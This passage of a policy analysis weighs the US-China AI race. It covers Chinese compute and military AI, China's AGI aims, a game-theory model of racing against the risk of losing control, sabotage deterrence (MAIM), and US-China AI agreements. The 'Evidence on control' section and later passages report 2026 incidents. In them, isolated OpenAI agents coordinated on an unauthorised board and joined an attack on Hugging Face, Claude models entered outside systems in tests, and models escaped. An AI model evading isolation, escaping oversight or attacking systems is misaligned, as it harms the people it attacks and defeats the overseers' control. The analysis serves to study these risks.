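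A delay like that would matter a lot. If each new Kimi model arrived 64 days behind the frontier, as the last one did, Moonshot would be about eight months behind just before each new release if it released every six months, and about 14 months behind if it released once a year. Other Chinese companies would release some models in between, but many of them rent the same sort of data centres. The forecasts of a delay come from anonymous sources, who spoke when the rule was only a week old.

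### Factories and offices

China is ahead in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new ones in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half the world's total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Many of these robots follow fixed programs and use little AI, but they give China more places to use AI in physical work and more engineers who know how to do it.

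Office work is harder to compare. China's internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, which is more than the American population but only about 37% of China's population. Surveys in the two countries use different questions, and they can count someone who tries a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day. There is no good late-2026 figure for how much work AI does in each economy, so the data don't support a confident claim that either country leads in adoption.

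### The People's Liberation Army

Chinese strategists describe modern military development in three stages. Armies first acquired machines, then computer networks, and are now acquiring AI. They call the third stage "intelligentized warfare", in which AI would help find targets, advise commanders, coordinate drones and influence what the enemy believes, so that one side could decide and act faster than the other. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was "on the horizon". Such documents are good evidence of the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) goals, but weak evidence of its current capabilities.

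*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined nearly 350 AI contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The purchases included uncrewed vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and software that predicts equipment failures. The paper estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes were prominent among the recipients, but newer private firms and universities also won many contracts.

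Much of this is the same dull, useful software that the Pentagon buys. The PLA does not publish its most secret contracts, so the records are incomplete. A notice also shows only that a unit tried to buy something, and the product may have arrived late or never worked.

Equipment is the best evidence, but there is less of it. Chinese troops brought robot dogs carrying rifles to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI and could reportedly drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. A military parade in Beijing that September included several large uncrewed aircraft. A remote operator could control a robot dog or an aircraft on parade, however, so it is hard to judge from footage how well the AI works.

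| Claim about the PLA | Basis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It wants AI to speed up commanders' decisions | White papers, officers' articles | Inferred from Chinese writing |
| Its units buy AI for intelligence and maintenance | Contract notices | Inferred from purchases |
| It has armed robots and large uncrewed aircraft | Exercises, arms shows, parades | Equipment seen in public |
| It can run a large campaign with AI | None in public | Unknown |

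The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on Chinese military power judged that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with leading American language models. It described Chinese interest in AI for uncrewed vehicles, intelligence, decision support and cyber operations. It said that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The report is worth reading because the Pentagon has access to secret intelligence, but the Pentagon also cites the Chinese threat when it asks Congress for money.

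Chinese officers are often less impressed with their own forces. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak sensors and AI that commanders could not trust. Party media have complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation, make decisions or handle surprises. Software that offers advice might help such officers, or they might accept whatever it recommends. Some of the self-criticism may be meant to win a bigger budget. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and investigations have removed many of its top commanders, including General Zhang Youxia, who came under investigation in January 2026.

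The United States is very probably ahead in military use of AI. More than 100,000 people use Maven, and it has supported thousands of real strikes. Nothing public suggests that the PLA has a system with a similar record of use. That lead could shrink quickly in a war that depended on cheap drones, because China makes most of the world's commercial drones and could build military versions in enormous numbers.

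### Is China racing to AGI?

The case that China is pursuing AGI begins with its companies' stated goals. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first aim, and that September he called AGI only a step toward superintelligence. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, and its executives would be unlikely to repeat a goal the government disliked.

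In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing's city government published measures to promote it the next month. The phrase is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as an ordinary chatbot, so these documents can be read as support for either an AGI programme or better chatbots.

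A government could also pursue AGI without announcing it. The Chinese Communist Party has more power than Washington to direct companies, move chips between them and keep a project secret. Even a policy of spreading AI through the economy needs good models, so it would be compatible with a race to AGI.

The best evidence against the view that China is pursuing AGI is the government's plans. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It calls for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, so building AGI would not by itself meet them. Xi also emphasised self-reliance and practical applications when he led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

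China's known funding is also small for a race to AGI. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Local governments and state banks spend more, but no public budget resembles the "Manhattan Project-like program" that the U.S.-China commission recommended. Chinese companies also keep publishing the weights of their best models, which lets American rivals use their work. A government would be unwise to allow this if it believed the first country to reach AGI would win everything.

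On this evidence, some Chinese companies are racing to AGI, while the Chinese state is mostly racing to use AI. That may change. If officials pooled several companies' computing power, stopped them from publishing weights or moved their best researchers into a secret laboratory, there would be a much stronger case that the state was racing to AGI too. Most of the questions Senator Banks sent the Pentagon in March were meant to detect such changes.

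### How Chinese writers read "Super Intelligence"

Chinese analyst Mei Yang (2026) sees Trump's renaming of AI as a sign that Washington is turning AI from a business into a national strategic project. In *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"*, an essay in Chinese, Mei notes that real superintelligence does not yet exist, so the name must serve a political purpose. It makes AI sound like an opportunity while Americans worry about jobs, privacy and data centres' electricity use. Companies adopted the name quickly because they hope for lighter regulation and more government support.

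Mei argues, less convincingly, that the administration will use "AI" for today's industry, which it will accelerate, and leave the dangers of "super intelligence" to long-term governance. The order doesn't make this division, because it calls today's AI "super intelligence" too.

Mei thinks the Super Intelligence Force, the group under Jay Clayton, resembles a familiar Chinese arrangement in which leaders choose a national task and then assemble people from several departments to carry it out. Mei expects the two countries to compete over AI development while cooperating to prevent some risks, and thinks the advantage will go to whoever first turns AI into national power.

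Jiang Yuhao thinks the new name distracts from AI's failure to do enough for the economy. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises the three paradoxes in Jiang's argument:

- Companies spend huge sums on AI, but productivity has risen mainly in the technology industry.
- AI handles tasks that people can write down, while much skilled work depends on knowledge that they can't. This is Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi.
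- A few large companies control research, and they prefer to replace workers instead of making them better at their jobs.

Jiang proposes open-source models, public computing and tools designed for workers, and cites AI Plus as the example. The argument about unwritten knowledge is strong for factory work but out of date for computing, where models now complete much harder tasks than editing documents or summarising meetings, which are among Jiang's examples. Jiang also offers no comparable evidence that AI Plus has raised productivity in China.

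Neither writer treats the new name as proof that the United States is about to build superintelligence, and neither urges China to build it first. Both are analysts, so their essays are weak evidence of what Xi thinks.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published in November by the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carries more weight. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

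The essay makes it hard to maintain Thomas Mahnken's 2025 suspicion that nobody in China is discussing AI safety. It also weakens the idea that Chinese leaders think only about robots and factories. A party journal would have little reason to warn of an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's old scenario of machines that design better machines, if its editors thought AI was just another version of electricity. But the essay is not a policy, and China could use such warnings to argue for international rules that slow American companies down.

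## Would winning the race make the United States safer?

Winning the race would probably make the United States safer if it could control the system it had built and China could neither copy that system nor stop the project before it finished. None of these conditions is safe to assume, and the usual argument for dominance leaves out the problem of control. The argument should still be taken seriously, because an American slowdown that China ignored could be worse than a race. The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have put very little in writing.

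### The argument for dominance

The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a long campaign by technology executives whose companies benefit from the idea of a race. Few people set out the whole argument, but it usually depends on four premises:

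1. Advanced AI will give the country that has it a decisive military advantage.
2. The country that gets there first can stay ahead.
3. China would misuse such an advantage.
4. If the United States slows down, China will take the lead.

Representative Ritchie Torres relied on the first two when he said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. The U.S.-China commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" makes little sense without them. Anthropic's more careful version compares two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens export controls, stops Chinese companies from learning from American models, and speeds up adoption of AI, so that democracies set the rules. In the other, it does not, and Chinese companies catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay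 ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Wang and Anthropic both had commercial interests, and tighter export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These interests justify checking the premises but not dismissing them.

### A decisive and lasting advantage

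The first premise would be true if AI could deliver the decisive cyberattack that Jim Mitre described to the Senate, but nothing so far comes close. Even with Maven's help, thousands of American strikes did not stop Iran from fighting for months. China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear weapons. A president who wanted to use an AI advantage against China would have to be nearly certain of destroying or blocking all of them, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that certain about a system that had never been used in a war.

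AI could still help the United States a great deal without being decisive, but even that might not make Americans safer. If Chinese leaders believed that AI could find their missiles, they would have good reason to build more or to fire earlier in a crisis.

The American lead in models is only about three to eight months. To stay ahead, the United States would have to gain a permanent advantage in that time or widen the lead. The lead might grow if AI does more and more AI research, since the best model would then help build the next one. It might also shrink if China steals American technology. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported in May that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. If he is right, China also gets some of what American companies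 gain by hurrying.

The lead in chips looks more durable, and export controls can protect it without anyone having to build more dangerous models faster. Supporting the controls is therefore consistent with opposing a race to superintelligence.

### China and the cost of caution

The third premise is plausible. The Chinese government already uses AI to watch its own citizens on a huge scale, and it has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force. However, other governments could misuse AI too, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about surveillance of Americans. The premise also justifies only keeping such a system out of China's hands. An agreement that nobody builds one would do that too, if each side could check that the other was complying.

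Whether caution would give China the lead depends on how much it delays American companies. The 90-day government review that Trump rejected in May is as long as a three-month lead, but only a little over a third as long as an eight-month one. The review would shrink the lead by less than 90 days, because a company can work on its next model while the government tests the current one. A later release would also delay Chinese developers' access to the model's answers.

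Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further and argues that safety rules affect the race so little that it isn't clear whether they help or hurt. This is persuasive for testing requirements, and especially for security rules, which would make models harder to steal, but not for a year-long halt.

In *America First*, the blogger mtslive asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. That probably overstates the American lead, because the best Chinese models are close behind. But if those models depend heavily on answers from American models and on rented American chips, a US slowdown would also slow China to some extent, though nobody has measured how much.

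### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two countries might race even if both would prefer that neither did. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without seeing what the other decides. If both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, it wins and gets 100, while the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average.

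Suppose also that the winner always keeps control of its system. If China holds back, the United States gets 100 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 50 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back.

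The exact numbers don't matter much. Each country does best to race, whatever its rival does, as long as a win is worth more than mutual restraint and an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat.

Suppose the winner has a probability p of losing control of its system, and that this would be a disaster for both countries, scored at −100. If China holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p to the United States, which is less than 60 when p is more than 20%. The table gives the scores with no such risk and with a 30% risk.

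| Choices | No risk: US, China | 30% risk: US, China |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only the US races | 100, 0 | 40, −30 |
| Only China races | 0, 100 | −30, 40 |
| Both race | 50, 50 | 5, 5 |

If the risk of losing control is 30%, the United States should hold back when it expects China to do the same, because its payoff is 60 rather than 40. If it expects China to race, it should race too, for a payoff of 5 rather than −30. The disaster can happen whoever wins, and racing gives the United States some chance of winning. The risk of losing control therefore makes a deal worth keeping, but it doesn't make holding back alone wise.

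Two people can agree about how likely a disaster is and still disagree about whether to race, because the 20% threshold depends on how the outcomes are scored. The threshold is (W − R) / (W − D), where W is the value of winning, R the value of mutual restraint and D the value of the disaster. If someone scores the disaster at −900 because they think losing control could kill everyone, the threshold falls to 4%. If they score it at 0 because they think it would be no worse than a Chinese victory, the threshold rises to 40%.

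The American lead also matters. If the United States expected an 80% chance of winning a race with China, it would prefer racing to mutual restraint as long as the risk of losing control of the AI was below about 11%. The administration seems fairly close to believing that the country is well ahead and that its engineers can handle whatever they build, which would leave it little reason to want a deal.

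### Evidence on control

The AI incidents of 2026 make it hard to argue that the risk is zero. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. It found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic's Claude models have also got into outside systems during tests.

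These were failures of control at two of the companies most likely to win the race for the United States. But people noticed and stopped them, and the models were nowhere near superintelligence. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to seize power. Nobody can derive a value for p from incidents like these, so they don't show whether it is above or below the 20% threshold. But they do suggest that the no-risk column, which the argument for dominance depends on, is the wrong one to use.

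### Verification and other omissions

The biggest thing missing from the game is verification, a way for each country to check what the other is doing. At a 30% risk, the United States should hold back only if it thinks China is more than about 64% likely to be holding back too. A promise from Xi would not make many American officials that confident, and a promise from Trump would probably be no more convincing to officials in Beijing.

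Inspections of data centres might make the United States safer. Large data centres are visible from space and use enormous amounts of electricity, and inspectors could count the chips inside. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same cluster can run a chatbot for schools or train a model to hack into power stations. Better training methods can also produce a stronger model without new chips. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, but it would restrict dangerous capabilities less directly.

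The game also has only one round. Real governments could slow down for a month, see whether the other side did the same, and speed up again if it didn't. That makes restraint less risky to try, but only if they can detect cheating within the month.

Another simplification is that the risk stays the same however many countries race. Two rivals in a hurry would probably test their systems less. If the risk was 20% with China racing alone, it would have to exceed about 47% with both racing before the United States did better to let China race alone. The increase needed is so large that this is a weak case for stopping alone.

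Finally, the game assumes that governments make the choice and that China wants to win. In practice, companies make most of the decisions, and American companies are racing one another. The Chinese state seems more interested in using AI than in reaching AGI first. If that is right, the United States is in the row where it races alone, and at a 30% risk, racing would lower its score from 60 to 40.

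### Would China let the United States win?

In the game, a country that holds back can only wait to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts instead that a rival would sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang had published his advertisement about winning the AI war only about six weeks earlier.

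"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival would have cause to fear an American superintelligence whether or not the United States could control it. China would be at America's mercy if the United States kept control, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't. China would therefore try to stop the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The responses it describes escalate from spying and covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to physical attacks on the data centres.

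The paper opposes a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, including a Manhattan Project-style program in the desert, which would be visible to satellites. It does not oppose competition, and it recommends making more chips in the United States and keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

In the game, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If a failed bid left the United States with a score of 20, and there was no risk of losing control, racing alone would beat mutual restraint only if the project had a better than even chance of surviving.

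One objection to MAIM is that a rival might not know when to act. There is no agreed test for AGI, let alone for a project that is about to go beyond it. China might attack too early and start a war over a system that posed little threat, or wait until an attack was useless. Supporters of MAIM can reply that spies only need to learn that a company has put a very large cluster to work on automated AI research, and that thousands of employees, suppliers and contractors could tell them. This is a fair answer for a huge project, but not for a breakthrough by a small team on computers it already has.

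Sabotage might also fail. A company can keep copies of its model in several places and restart a training run, so an attack may delay it by only a few weeks. The rival could then attack again or escalate, but each escalation makes a war more likely, and a missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack by a nuclear power on American soil. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments reduce this danger by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and possibly allowing inspections.

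MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss, while MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on a guess about someone else's research. The paper is therefore more convincing as a warning that a bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage than as a plan for keeping the peace. If the warning is even partly right, an all-out American race would be more dangerous than the four premises imply.

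### "What about China?"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The Center for American Progress reports that the number later passed 1,300 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Dario Amodei signed it.

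Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Some headlines wrongly said that they wanted a slowdown. The employees warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted Washington to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how the pacing would work.

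thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired the distinction between preparing to intervene and intervening now, which he thought allowed more people to sign. It probably did. It also let the companies endorse the statement without slowing anything down. The AI Daily Brief lists the complaints that followed, including that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

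The second complaint has some merit, but it leaves out the competition between companies. A company that stops alone loses to its competitors, much as a country does, but a government can make all the companies stop at once.

The usual reply in Washington was "What about China?" That is a good question about a unilateral halt, and at a 30% risk the game also favors not halting alone. It is a poor reply to this statement, because the signatories asked for an international effort. Anyone worried about China should want to know whether such an effort could be verified. Finding out is much of what the employees wanted the government to do, and officials can start that work without slowing any American model.

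### What Trump and Xi have agreed

In November 2024, before Trump returned to office, Biden and Xi reached a narrow agreement that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China raised AI as a subject for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) found that no talks had followed by May 2026.

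That month the two leaders met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic similarly thinks safety talks are more likely to succeed if the United States leads. This argument has some merit, since the country that expects to lose a race gains most from calling it off. But by the same reasoning, the leader has less to gain from a deal, and China had asked to discuss AI before the Beijing meeting.

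China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, each government published a list of their agreements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House fact sheet match closely. Both describe a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

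The White House said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. If the two governments' accounts differ on the name, they may also differ on harder issues.

Berkowitz also points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The OpenAI escape would be a useful test case. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American company next year, Washington would want to know whether it was an accident or an attack. A channel could help if officials in Beijing were willing to admit an embarrassing mistake within hours.

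Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Trump said afterwards that they agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement. He first described it as an agreement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

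Bessent's two versions differ greatly. An admiral who ordered an attack by drones that choose their own targets would comply with the second version, because a person launched the operation, but might well violate the first. The second would change almost nothing, since neither country is known to let software start a war. The first would be stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which does not require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon has not announced any change to that directive.

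The Chinese account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". He is speaking about AI in general and does not mention military decisions. The declaration that the two men agreed to with Vladimir Putin the same day, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

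| Subject | Who has put it in writing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | Both governments | Any limit on what either side builds |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Which incidents count |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | China, as something to conclude "as soon as possible" | The memorandum |
| AI under human control | China, as Xi's words | An American text, and a definition of control |
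| Humans involved in military decisions | Neither, in any joint text | Everything except Bessent's account |

China can't be held to an agreement that exists only in Bessent's television interview. He may be reporting the conversation accurately, and leaders often agree on things before officials write them down. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The UN talks in Geneva might produce a written rule on autonomous weapons, though not before 2028.

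None of these documents would slow the race to superintelligence, because they do not limit training, computing power or automated research and do not require inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They have yet to publish even one sentence on military decisions with matching English and Chinese wording.
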